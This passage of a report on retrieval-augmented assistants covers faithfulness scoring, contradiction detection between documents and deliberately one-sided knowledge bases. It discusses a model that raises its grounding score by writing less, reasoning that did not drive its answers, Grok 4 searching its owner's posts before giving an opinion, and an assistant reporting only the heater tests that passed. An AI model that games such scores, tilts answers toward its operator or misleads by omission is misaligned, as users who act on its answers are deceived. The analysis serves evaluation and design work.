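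|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Basic, one document (175) | 79.4% | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| Worded unlike the document (125) | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| One document supersedes another (20) | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Needs every relevant document (20) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer not in the collection (20) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vector search did worst overall, even on questions that the researchers worded to suit it. They suggest this is because embedding models are trained on public text, which contains few internal project names and acronyms. Companies that use vector search alone have good reason to test keyword search as well.

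The superseded documents are the most relevant to the retailer's problem. A correct answer had to give the current fact, and extra checks caught answers that gave only the old one. Accuracy closely followed search quality. Keyword search found 83% of the documents needed for these questions and led to 90% correct answers, while vector search found 55% and led to 60%. GPT-5.4 apparently answered well when it had both versions, which is more encouraging than the *HoH* results for 2024 models.

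But there were only 20 such questions, so each one is worth five points. A language model wrote them after reading both documents, and their wording may hint that something changed, which an ordinary customer's question would not do. The whole benchmark has other limits. GPT-5.4 graded its own answers, the chat threads stay on topic more than real ones do, and the researchers expect to correct some of the reference answers as other people test their systems.

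The main tests treat a false or outdated passage very differently:

| Test | An answer that repeats a false passage | A right answer from training that contradicts the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | Full marks | Loses marks |
| FACTS Grounding | Passes | Fails |
| FaithEval, false-passage questions | Earns the point | Loses the point |
| EnterpriseRAG | Full marks for faithfulness, but must also mention any contradiction between passages | Loses marks for faithfulness |
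| EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Scores zero if it conflicts with the reference answer | Rarely arises, because the company is invented |

### When the documents do not contain the answer

A faithful model should abstain when its passages don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) made this behavior easier to study by analyzing results separately for sufficient passages, which contain enough information for a definite answer, and insufficient ones. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with sufficient passages, but with insufficient ones they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They also answered some of those questions correctly, because a model can sometimes fill a gap with knowledge from its training.

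Newer results conflict on how well models handle missing evidence. In the 227 EnterpriseRAG cases with missing evidence, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer 42.7% of the time, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6% of the time. Instructions helped less here than with contradictions, clearly improving only two of the 13 models. Yet in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 handled all 20 missing-answer questions correctly with every search method.

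Part of the difference is in the scoring. Miao and colleagues count an answer from trained knowledge as a failure to refuse, even if it is right. By that rule, a model fails if it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and given a passage that doesn't name it. Their claim that Qwen3-30B-Instruct "hallucinated" in 93.4% of these cases therefore overstates the number of false answers, by an amount nobody has measured. Redwood Inference, by contrast, doesn't exist, so no model could know about it from training, and abstaining was the only reasonable response.

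GPT-5.4 is also newer than the models in the Chinese test, and it had no long list of instructions to follow. Its score of 20 out of 20 is good news, but it is still consistent with a true failure rate of about one in seven. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* found that the result also depends heavily on the system's policy. An organization should probably write its own unanswerable questions, similar enough to its documents that the search returns something plausible.

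The way a benchmark counts abstentions can also favor guessing. Cheng and colleagues tested models on questions that required a web search. OpenAI's o3 answered 75% correctly and declined 7%, which left about 18% wrong. GPT-5 mini answered 68% correctly and declined 23%, so about 10% were wrong. A ranking by correct answers puts o3 ahead, but a help desk might well prefer GPT-5 mini, because a customer who gets no answer can ask a person, while one who gets a wrong answer may act on it.

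### The case for faithfulness

Faithfulness is still a sensible target for most company assistants. Anyone can check whether the passage supports the answer without knowing the subject or finding the truth independently. Judging correctness takes an expert or an up-to-date reference, and the company may have neither. Faithfulness makes even more sense as a target for private facts, since the model has no other source for them.

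Traceable answers also make errors easier to fix. If the retailer's assistant cites the old returns page, an employee can find the page and tell its content owner, which wouldn't be possible if the assistant had produced "30 days" from training.

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bloomberg gave 55 employees a standard RAG assistant for a month, and it handled about 4,000 questions. Without good tracing, the assistant sometimes invented links, cited real documents that did not contain the claim, or cited long documents in which the relevant text was hard to find.

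Their remedy first has a model copy out relevant passages word for word. Software then checks what share of the five-word sequences in each passage also appears in the document it cites. It keeps the passage if the share is above 70%, trims it if the match is partial, and looks for the right source among the other documents if nothing matches. A second request to the model turns the surviving passages into an answer. On about 500 questions from the trial, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that cited a document it had not retrieved fell from 18% to zero, and the share that cited at least one document chosen by experts rose from 73% to 93%.

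The software compares words directly, so its check is more predictable than a language model's judgment, but it would still pass a word-for-word copy of the retailer's old rule.

### What a high score can hide

A model can raise its faithfulness score by writing less. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that training one model with a reward for grounding alone raised its grounding from 24% to 47% by one judge's count, but lowered its coverage of the points a good answer should include from 23% to 14%. Its average number of claims fell from 21 to about 15. But Qwen3-4B, trained the same way, more than doubled its grounding without losing coverage. Training Qwen3-4B only to cover more points lowered its grounding from 15% to 8%. Tracking both measures while tuning an assistant would show whether improving one has lowered the other.

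EnterpriseRAG adds a coverage score for this reason. A judge lists the relevant claims in the passages and sorts them into core and supplementary ones:

coverage = 0.7 × share of core claims included + 0.3 × share of supplementary claims included

Suppose the retailer's new page gives the 60-day limit, requires a receipt and excludes sale items. An assistant that answers only "You have 60 days" scores 100% for faithfulness and, because the formula treats exceptions as supplementary, 70% for coverage. Mentioning the receipt raises coverage to 85%, but the answer would still mislead a customer who bought a sale item.

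Coverage also counts only what the search returned. EnterpriseRAG-Bench can detect documents that the search missed because its researchers know what is in the whole collection. Neither score would have caught the doubts missing from the Columbia minutes. To find such omissions, an evaluator has to ask people who know the subject what a good answer should contain, and write down what they say before looking at the documents.

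Slant is even harder to detect with a score that checks one claim at a time. An assistant that relied on one-sided help articles about store credit could recommend store credit in five accurate, fully supported sentences and score 100% on faithfulness. It might also score high on coverage, because the judge would take its list of relevant claims from the same articles.

A faithfulness score may not reflect outdated content, even when the search works well. If the model receives both the old and the current returns page, and one gives a deadline of "30 days" and the other "60 days", a judge that checks only whether some passage supports the claim will score either answer 100%. Removing the old page might sharply reduce the number of customers who hear the wrong deadline without changing the score. The evaluator or the software has to compare the two pages to detect the problem.

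## Tests of systems that detect contradictions

A system that compared the retailer's two returns pages could detect a contradiction that a faithfulness score misses. Researchers have built several such systems and tested them mostly on contradictions they planted themselves. Much of the earlier work on knowledge conflicts aimed instead to make models rely more heavily on their documents.

### Making a model rely more on its documents

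This aim made sense in 2023. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's LLaMA model answered "Two" when given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times Argentina had won. The error was partly due to LLaMA's outdated training data.

Their remedy was context-aware decoding. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, after giving every candidate a score. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

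adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

The number α sets the strength of the exaggeration. In an invented example, LLaMA scores "Two" at 5 with or without the document, and the document raises "Three" from 1 to 4. Ordinary decoding picks "Two". With α = 1, "Two" stays at 5 (2 × 5 − 5) but "Three" reaches 7 (2 × 4 − 1), so the model answers "Three". On passages with swapped answers, the largest LLaMA model tested followed the passage on 9.6% of questions without the method and 37.7% with it.

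Current models seldom need this push to follow a document. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed a single false sentence at least 97% of the time. A method that amplifies documents also amplifies their errors. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four small open models, using facts each model reliably got right and documents with a wrong answer swapped in. For example, all four models named Paris as the capital of France until they were given a document that replaced it with Lyon. With the altered documents, ordinary decoding gave the right answer 1% to 5% of the time, and context-aware decoding less than 1%.

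Context-aware decoding also lowered scores when the document was right. On one set of ordinary questions, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 32% to 15%. The exaggeration affects where an answer stops, so Llama kept writing after giving the right name, while Qwen cut "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". The scoring required an exact match, so some of these losses come from the form of the answer. *CoCoA* (2025) had already warned that a fixed strength can over-correct when the document and the model agree. In this test, its own adjustable method also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on another question set from 29% to 7%.

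Jiang and colleagues propose deciding at each word whether to favor the document or the model's trained knowledge. If the model's top candidate is more probable with the document than without it, their method amplifies the document's influence. Otherwise it moves back toward trained knowledge. This raised the share of right answers that models kept when given a wrong document to between 16% and 33%. Accuracy with correct documents mostly held up, although Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60% to 48% on one question set. The method needs the model's internal scores, so it can't work with services that return only text.

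Some researchers still pursue the older aim. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small controls that adjust how much each layer's stored knowledge contributes to an answer. Their method beat the best competing method by up to 3.5 points, but by an average of only 0.6 on the larger of two models. They also let the controls strengthen trained knowledge, because documents may be unreliable.

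Relying more on documents works well for a well-kept collection of private rules, but it can't help a model choose between two conflicting returns pages or reject a document that gets a public fact wrong. In those cases the system should notice the disagreement, which models often fail to do unaided. In Miao and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, flagged 44% of contradictions, while DeepSeek-V3.1, a related model that does not, flagged 30%.

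### Context-Driven Decomposition

Context-Driven Decomposition, published in May 2026, has the model write out the comparison. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, put five steps into one prompt. Suppose someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the search returns a page repeating the myth that it does. The model should then:

1. Extract the document's answer, which is yes.
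2. State its own answer from training, which is no.
3. Compare the two and note that they conflict.
4. Isolate the disputed premise, that cracking damages the joints, and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

The researchers took 2,250 public questions with their original passages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write an altered version of each passage. They then tested the same model on the altered passages. "Plain instruction" in the table is a prompt to put well-established facts ahead of the passage if they conflict, without going through the steps.

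| Alteration | Standard RAG | Plain instruction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Shifted date | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Average | 63.0% | 73.5% | 78.1% |

The plain instruction, which takes one paragraph in a prompt, produced about 70% of the total gain. Neither approach clearly helped with shifted dates, the alteration most like an outdated document.

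The five steps also lowered accuracy on the original, correct passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. At these rates, if 5% of an organization's passages were wrong, standard RAG would answer about 83.8% of questions correctly and the five steps about 67.7%. The five steps would answer more questions correctly than standard RAG only if more than 54% of the passages were wrong. Chen and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool and do not recommend it for general use. They do not report the plain instruction's accuracy on correct passages, which a builder would want to know before adopting it.

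Oddly, the method did better with altered passages than with correct ones. Without any passage, Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions, so its own knowledge can't account for 78.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered passages still contained enough evidence for the right answer, and that their scoring may have credited some hedged replies. The model also gave its "own" answer with the document already in its context, so the document may have influenced that answer.

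The researchers tried to limit the damage by running the five steps only on suspicious questions, but their selection was barely better than random. Gemini scored each passage for contradiction, and the 30% of questions with the highest scores went through the steps. Accuracy on altered passages was 68.5%, while choosing 30% at random would have given about 67.5%.

The Claude models gained less, with increases of 2.2 points for Haiku 4.5, 4.6 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.6 points for Opus 4.6. They had less room to improve because they already answered 76% to 79% correctly with standard RAG. Their accuracy with standard RAG may have been higher because a different company's model wrote the altered passages.

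In the worst-case test, the researchers made a popular misconception the only document available for each of 500 questions. Standard RAG answered 15.0% of the questions correctly, and the five-step method answered 62.0% correctly. The standard prompt told the model to answer "based on the context", so the 15.0% partly reflects the model following that instruction. Real searches seldom return a single page chosen to mislead, so this score does not estimate how often a working assistant would be wrong.

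### When the stated reason did not produce the answer

The five steps leave a written record of why the model accepted or rejected a document, which an auditor might want to rely on. To test whether the record influenced the answer, Chen and colleagues inserted a false line into it ("I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists") and then had the model finish.

Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, so the written reasoning evidently affected its answers. But the inserted line is also an instruction, and Gemini may have just obeyed it. The Claude models' accuracy changed by no more than about 7% in relative terms, and it rose slightly for Sonnet and Opus. Although the five steps had made Claude more accurate, contradicting its written reasoning hardly changed its answers. Claude may have reached them in a way the record doesn't show, or it may have recognized the inserted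 line as a mistake and ignored it.

An organization therefore shouldn't treat an AI's explanation, such as "I rejected this page because it is outdated," as proof of why the page was rejected. The organization could test the explanation by changing the page's date and asking again.

### Checking documents at upload

The methods above run while someone is waiting for an answer. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) moved the main check to when someone adds a document. For each new passage, the system finds the 30 most similar stored passages, drops any that are from the same file or have a similarity below 0.55, and has GPT-4o mini compare the new passage with each remaining one separately. The model looks for claims about the same thing, measure and period before deciding whether they conflict.

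If the system finds a conflict, it withholds the new passage and shows a person both texts. That person can keep the old one, replace it, keep both with a label linking them, or write a new version. In March, the retailer's employee would upload the 60-day page and immediately see the 30-day page beside it. This is a good time to ask, because the employee probably knows why the rule changed, though they may not know who has the authority to settle the conflict.

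Precision is the share of the check's alarms that are real contradictions, and recall is the share of real contradictions it finds. On pairs of PDF passages with planted changes, precision was 95.1% and recall was 78.7%. The model found 67.4% of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, but the similarity filter would have kept some of those pairs from reaching it, which would have lowered the share found to about 59.5%.

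On the PDFs, the missed contradictions were typically between passages that were identical except for one name or number. The model identified the difference but classified it as immaterial. This is a problem for the retailer, because changing "30 days" to "60 days" is the same kind of edit. A builder could add a simple rule that flags any two nearly identical passages with different numbers.

Zahweh and colleagues uploaded original and altered versions of 100 documents to measure the effect on answers. The table shows the results with ordinary vector search for the 200 questions about altered passages.

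| Collection | Altered passage reached the model | Correct answers | Answers with the altered fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0% | 66.5% | 0% |
| Everything admitted | 85.0% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Checked at upload | 18.0% | 63.5% | 0.5% |

The check kept most of the bad passages away from the model, but the 2.5-point gain in correct answers could be due to chance. The bad passages did little damage even without the check, because many of the swapped names were implausible and the model seldom repeated them. With a second ranking method, the altered documents mostly made the model decline to answer more often. Plausible old policies would probably do more harm, so the check might help more with those. But the test used a program that always chose correctly in place of a person, and real employees would sometimes keep the wrong page.

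The system also compares the top five passages from each search and attaches a warning to the answer if they conflict. It warned on 81% of the affected questions where both versions had reached the model, and on 14.5% of a group of questions with no conflicting passages. These checks took nearly ten extra model requests per question. They would still be useful for documents loaded before the upload check existed.

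### Letting software settle the conflict

*ConflictRAG* and Transparent Conflict Resolution resolve disagreements during the search, without human involvement. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares all ten pairs of the five retrieved passages. A small classifier handles the 73% of pairs it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. This method reached 90.8% accuracy at 38% of the cost of using the language model for every pair, which reached 95.1%.

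The system then sorts each conflict by type. For differences of opinion, it presents each view with its source. For conflicts over time, it uses the newest document, which would be wrong for the customer whose February order falls under the old rule. For conflicts of fact, it rates the sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other passages. The researchers admit that the consistency rating can favor a wrong majority, such as the retailer's scattered copies of the 30-day rule. Leaving out this rating reduced the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1 points, so a company with many duplicates could reasonably omit it.

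On three question sets, *ConflictRAG* scored 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points higher than its best rival, a single prompt that told the model to find, classify and resolve conflicts. The lead shrinks to between 3.1 and 3.7 points after a correction for the grading model's possible bias toward *ConflictRAG*'s structured answers. On one set, standard RAG scored 49.2%, the prompt 63.1% and *ConflictRAG* 68.9%, so a prompt alone again produced about 70% of the improvement over standard RAG.

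The conflicts in that set are synthetic, because it comes from Xie and colleagues' 2023 study, in which ChatGPT wrote the passages supporting false answers. Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless call the set naturally occurring. They had GPT-4o inject conflicts into another of the three sets. Only the remaining set, made of ambiguous questions, has conflicts that nobody planted.

Transparent Conflict Resolution, from January 2026, deals with conflicts between a document and the model's training. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, calculate three scores, for whether the passage is on the subject, whether its facts are consistent, and whether the model could probably answer unaided. A passage that is on the subject but factually inconsistent signals a conflict. The system feeds the scores to the model with the question, and a person can inspect them. On conflicts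 generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, detection had an F1 score of 84.3. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 100.)

Models replaced their own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the third score was low and 4% when it was high. The paper claims that the method reduced cases of misleading text overriding a correct answer by 29.3 points. However, its results table labels that measure as better when lower, but shows it rising from 19.5 to 61.9 for Llama-3-8B. Either the label or the claim must be wrong, so this result shouldn't count in the method's favor. A test on real web pages gave a more usable result. Given one Google result per question, Llama-3-8B answered 54.8% correctly using the method, against 51.2% for the best rival.

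The four systems differ most in what they trust when sources disagree:

| System | What it compares | What settles a conflict | Conflicts in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Driven Decomposition | Document and model | The model's view of established facts | Planted |
| Upload check | New and stored documents | A person | Planted, plus 190 real pairs from Wikipedia |
| *ConflictRAG* | Documents with one another and with the model | Source ratings, with documents preferred to the model | Two synthetic sets and one natural set |
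| Transparent Conflict Resolution | Document and model | The model, guided by three scores | Mostly synthetic, plus some ordinary web pages |

### Planted contradictions and real ones

Researchers plant contradictions in test documents so that they know where each one is. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests as unrealistic for legal work, but their own test is also synthetic. They insert six kinds of contradiction into generated legal documents. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) also uses generated conflicts to test how well models detect contradictions.

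*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions that nobody had planted. Its tool, CLAIRE, takes a fact, searches the rest of Wikipedia for evidence against it, and shows the result to a person. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. At least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts therefore seem to contradict something else in the encyclopedia. In a larger collection of confirmed cases, more than half involved conflicting numbers, and many of those numbers differed by one.

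Nearly half of CLAIRE's alarms were false, compared with only 7 of the 173 items that the upload check sent for review. The main reason may be that contradictions are rarer in real collections than in the PDF test, where more than a third of the compared pairs conflicted. In that test, the model wrongly flagged 9 of the 396 pairs that did not conflict. If a company's collection produced 10,000 pairs, of which 100 conflicted, the check would find 79 contradictions and raise 225 false alarms at the same rates. Reviewing all 304 alerts at five minutes each would take about 25 hours.

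The company couldn't easily adjust this balance. GPT-4o mini reported at least 85% confidence in every conflict it flagged on two sets of test sentences, so the system's 40% cutoff never changed a result. Still, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, which flags possible conflicts for people to review, than with their usual tools.

### Errors that no comparison finds

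A system that compares documents can't detect an error that all of them repeat. For example, the handbook, the FAQ and the trade association's code may all include the retailer's promise to answer complaints within five working days. The upload check would admit all three, and *ConflictRAG*'s consistency rating would score them higher because they agree.

Comparing documents with the model's training can catch an error about a public fact that the documents share, but the training may be older than the documents. A model whose training data predates Argentina's third World Cup win might flag a correct page listing three wins as contradicting established history. A high score for answering without the documents doesn't prevent this, because a model can give a confident answer that is out of date. Dates and validity periods would help more here than another judgment from the model.

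For most private facts, the model has no knowledge of its own to compare with the page it is given. If asked for its own answer about a company's hotel allowance, it can only guess, reply that it doesn't know, or repeat the figure on the page. If it repeats the figure, the record will show two sources in agreement, although both answers came from the same page.

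## Evidence on deliberately one-sided collections

Documents that agree can still mislead if someone has removed the ones that disagreed. A system that compares the remaining documents would find no contradiction. The Columbia minutes, which left out doubts, show that a record can become one-sided without anyone intending it, but an organization could also choose documents to create a particular impression.

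### Ordinary selection and selection meant to mislead

Every knowledge base is selective. A manufacturer includes the approved manual and leaves out the drafts, and a retailer may want its help articles to sound cheerful. Some collections are also openly one-sided. *W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of about 15 people who used a retrieval system to help draft bids for US government contracts. The system drew on the company's past proposals, contracts and capability presentations. Bids are meant to persuade, and the officials who read them know who wrote them.

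Selection becomes misleading when someone leaves documents out because of their content and readers assume that the rest give a fair picture. One way to check is to imagine the assistant stating its selection rule. Few readers would mind hearing that it searches only approved manuals, but they would stop trusting an answer about product safety if they heard that it searches only the safety tests the company's products passed.

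Suppose the retailer sells its own brand of heater. In ten laboratory tests, the heater passes eight and overheats in two. The retailer puts only the eight favorable reports in its knowledge base. When a customer asks whether the heater is safe, the assistant replies that it passed all eight tests on file, and cites them. The answer is faithful to the knowledge base, and every statement in it is true.

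A little arithmetic shows how much the omission matters. Assume that a safe heater passes each test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 70%, and that the customer starts with even odds. If the eight passes were the complete record, the odds that the heater is safe would be

(0.95 ÷ 0.70)^8 ≈ 11.5 to 1

or about 92%. The two failures multiply those odds by (0.05 ÷ 0.30)², which brings them down to about 0.32 to 1, or 24%. The customer should go from fairly confident to rather worried, although nobody has corrected a word in the eight reports.

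Outsiders can also plant misleading documents in a collection, but that is an attack on the organization and not a choice it made.

### How the mix of sources reaches the output

Dhulipala and colleagues designed W-RAG, a system for drafting long company documents from several knowledge bases, to solve an honest problem. When software ranks every passage in one list, a large collection can crowd out smaller ones that the draft also needs. W-RAG ranks the passages within each source and gives each source a share of the space in the prompt:

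space for a source = (its weight ÷ 100) × total space

The system suggests the weights, and a person can change them. The researchers tested it with four knowledge bases of about 500 public documents each, covering corporate papers, science, regulation and market news. GPT-4.1 wrote drafts from 100 detailed briefs. On reports about mergers and acquisitions, the drafts met 71% of the listed requirements on average, compared with 35% for ordinary RAG. Controlling the mix can therefore make a document more complete.

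The same control could also keep most of a source out of the prompt. If the prompt has room for 8,000 tokens of documents, a source with a weight of 5 gets 400 tokens, which is half of one passage at OpenAI's default size. An organization could truthfully say that its assistant consults the regulations while giving them almost no space.

To test how much the weights matter, Dhulipala and colleagues had the system draft each company policy four times with weights they set by hand. The weights were always 40, 35, 20 and 5, but each time a different source got the 5. They compared every sentence of the draft with the retrieved passages and credited it to the source of the most similar passage. If no passage was similar enough, they counted the sentence as the model's own synthesis. Each source's measured share of the finished policies rose and fell with its weight.

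The method itself partly produces the result. A sentence such as "The company will review this policy every year" could resemble a passage from any source. If most of the passages come from corporate papers, the closest match probably will too, even if the model wrote the sentence from its training. The paper reports the results only as charts, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

In the main experiment, the match between intended and measured shares averaged 0.60 to 0.74 across the four subject areas, where 1 is perfect. The paper calls these figures divergences, but its divergence measure cannot reach 0.74, so they must be matching scores. With weights of 40, 35, 20 and 5, even a draft that ignored them and drew equally on all four sources would score about 0.93, as long as every sentence matched some source. The published scores are lower, probably because much of the text matched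 no source closely.

The mix of sources still very likely affects the output, since a model can hardly use regulations it never receives. A stronger test would put a fact, such as a legal limit, in only one source and record how often it appears in drafts as that source's weight falls.

An organization can skew the mix of sources its AI retrieves without a weighting system, because ordinary ranking tends to favor larger collections. For example, a help center's ten articles praising store credit could crowd out its one line about cash refunds.

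### Effects on the people who use the assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on slanted assistants, though the experiment did not involve documents. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write an online post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

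The survey result is more worrying. Wanting to finish sooner might explain why a writer accepted a suggested sentence, but not why the writer's own stated opinion changed. The survey was part of the same experiment, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) reports two controlled experiments on people searching for information. Compared with people who used ordinary web search, those who used a conversational search system asked more questions that favored their existing beliefs. They also saw a narrower range of views and became more polarized. A system that openly reinforced their opinions could make this worse.

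In those experiments, neither adding references nor using a model that challenged the user's view did much to reduce the narrowing. This is discouraging for organizations that rely on citations to keep an assistant from misleading users. The customer with the heater, for example, could open all eight reports and find nothing wrong with them.

Both studies are old for research on language models, and both concerned public controversies. The effect could be stronger or weaker for workplace questions. Most people can check a slanted suggestion about social media against some experience of their own, but a new employee asking about a supplier's record may have no experience with that supplier. The employee can, however, ask a colleague, and may find out within weeks that the supplier delivers late.

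The writing experiment probably applies best to drafting tools. An employee who writes a purchasing recommendation with an assistant that suggests only one supplier's strengths is much like the people writing about social media. The search experiments are closer to the situation of a manager who has already made a decision and asks the assistant for reasons to support it. The manager's questions and the collection could then both favor the same answer.

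Together, the results from Jakesch and colleagues and Dhulipala and colleagues make it plausible that a one-sided collection would change what employees believe. Neither study traced the effect from the collection to readers' beliefs, because Jakesch and colleagues set the model's opinion directly and Dhulipala and colleagues did not test readers. An organization could test it by giving some staff an assistant with the full collection and others an assistant without the unfavorable documents, then comparing their decisions.

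### An official doctrine and an owner's opinions

In May 2024, a research institute under China's internet regulator announced a language model based largely on President Xi Jinping's political philosophy. Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* reports that the regulator called the closed system "secure and reliable" and that the model was still in internal testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Chinese chatbot was trained on President Xi Jinping's philosophies on socialism*, its makers also used seven specialist knowledge bases and started from an existing Chinese open-source model.

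The slant was almost certainly deliberate, because the regulator announced the choice of sources. It is less clear how the sources influence the model's answers. AP's *China’s latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping’s political ideology* describes the databases as training material, which would mean the slant comes from what the model learned in training and not from documents it retrieves. The term "knowledge base" could describe either design. A slant from training would be harder to correct than one from retrieved documents.

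The chatbot clearly drew on a deliberately narrow collection, but it's a weak case of deception because anyone who used it could know which doctrine it followed. China extended the policy in October 2025 with guidelines for government departments at all levels that use large AI models. The guidelines direct departments to take Xi's doctrine as their guide, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

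Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is nearly the reverse case, because its behavior was visible but the intent behind it was unclear. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports that it sometimes looked up Musk's position before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. When asked to say in one word which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, the model searched the social network X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Hamas" or "Gaza".

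Willison (2025) also quotes xAI's explanation. When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but because it identified itself as xAI's model, it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align its answer with theirs. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the details. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) covers the new prompt.

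If this account is right, nobody chose Musk's posts as the source. The model could search a whole social network and narrowed its search to one person. xAI had an obvious interest in denying intent, but its explanation is believable, and it should concern ordinary companies too. Many builders tell an assistant which company it works for and let it word its own searches. The assistant might conclude that it should take the company's side and search for "benefits of store credit" when the customer asked only how refunds work.

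### Why a company's slant would be hard to see

Neither case involved a company filtering its own documents to mislead customers or staff. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such filtering. Willison could see Grok's search terms, and Musk's posts were public. A customer of the retailer, by contrast, sees only the answer and perhaps a few links, and has no reason to suspect that two test reports are missing from the collection. Employees may know more, but they could mistake a missing report for one they lack permission to open.

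Outsiders can partly test a collection against public facts. For example, a journalist could ask a company's assistant about products that a regulator has recalled and check whether it mentions the recalls. If it doesn't, the collection may be slanted or just out of date.

An investigator with access to a company's files could check whether the missing documents follow a pattern. Suppose the company has a long list of product tests, half of them unfavorable, and the eight missing from its knowledge base are all unfavorable. If tests were left out at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256 (0.5^8), so the cause is almost certainly systematic, but it need not be an intention to mislead. The legal department might keep every failure report in a restricted folder, and software that copies only the open folders would produce the same gap. To establish intent, the investigator would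 need something like an email asking a colleague to remove the reports.

Even the email might be ambiguous. "Please remove the two failed tests, they're confusing customers" could come from someone hiding a danger, or from someone who believes the laboratory made a mistake. The investigator would have to find out whether the company had grounds for that belief, and whether it also removed favorable reports with the same fault.

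### What a business customer may impose

Most organizations use a model that another company developed, and that company's rules limit what they can tell it to do. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 29, 2026) reorganizes the rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those constraints. A developer here is whoever builds on the model, such as the retailer.

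This leaves room for ordinary selection. Businesses pay for this kind of direction, such as limiting an assistant to returns and deliveries or giving it a cheerful tone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, also gives a reason for not letting models choose which instructions to obey. If models chose based on what was good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

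Earlier versions of the Model Spec prohibited misleading users by omission. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the instruction "Do not lie, either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context." Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* adds that developers could not have the model pose as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda, and that OpenAI could cut off developers who broke its policies.

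But the rule against lying was not among the strictest. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" as user-level rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, describes user-level rules as defaults that users or developers can override, unlike root-level rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest version with the previous one and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". If the rule against lying still has the same rank, a business might be able to loosen it with an explicit instruction, at least until OpenAI enforced its other policies.

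The current definition of honesty leaves a larger gap. Newsroom America summarizes it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, so an assistant that never received the two failed heater tests meets the standard when it reports eight passes. The table is an interpretation of how these rules apply to the retailer, since OpenAI has not ruled on these cases.

| What the retailer does | What the model receives | Likely result under the rules |
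|---|---|---|
| Limits the assistant to returns and deliveries | The instruction | The model should comply |
| Supplies all ten tests and orders it to say that none failed | The instruction and the failures | The order conflicts with honesty |
| Supplies all ten and tells it to discuss only the passes | The instruction and the failures | Disputable, but the older wording on omitted context counts against it |
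| Supplies only the eight passes | Eight favorable reports | The model has no visible conflict to act on |

A retailer that wanted to mislead customers would therefore have good reason to edit the collection rather than the instructions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The instruction to discuss only the passes would make a better example than an order to lie.

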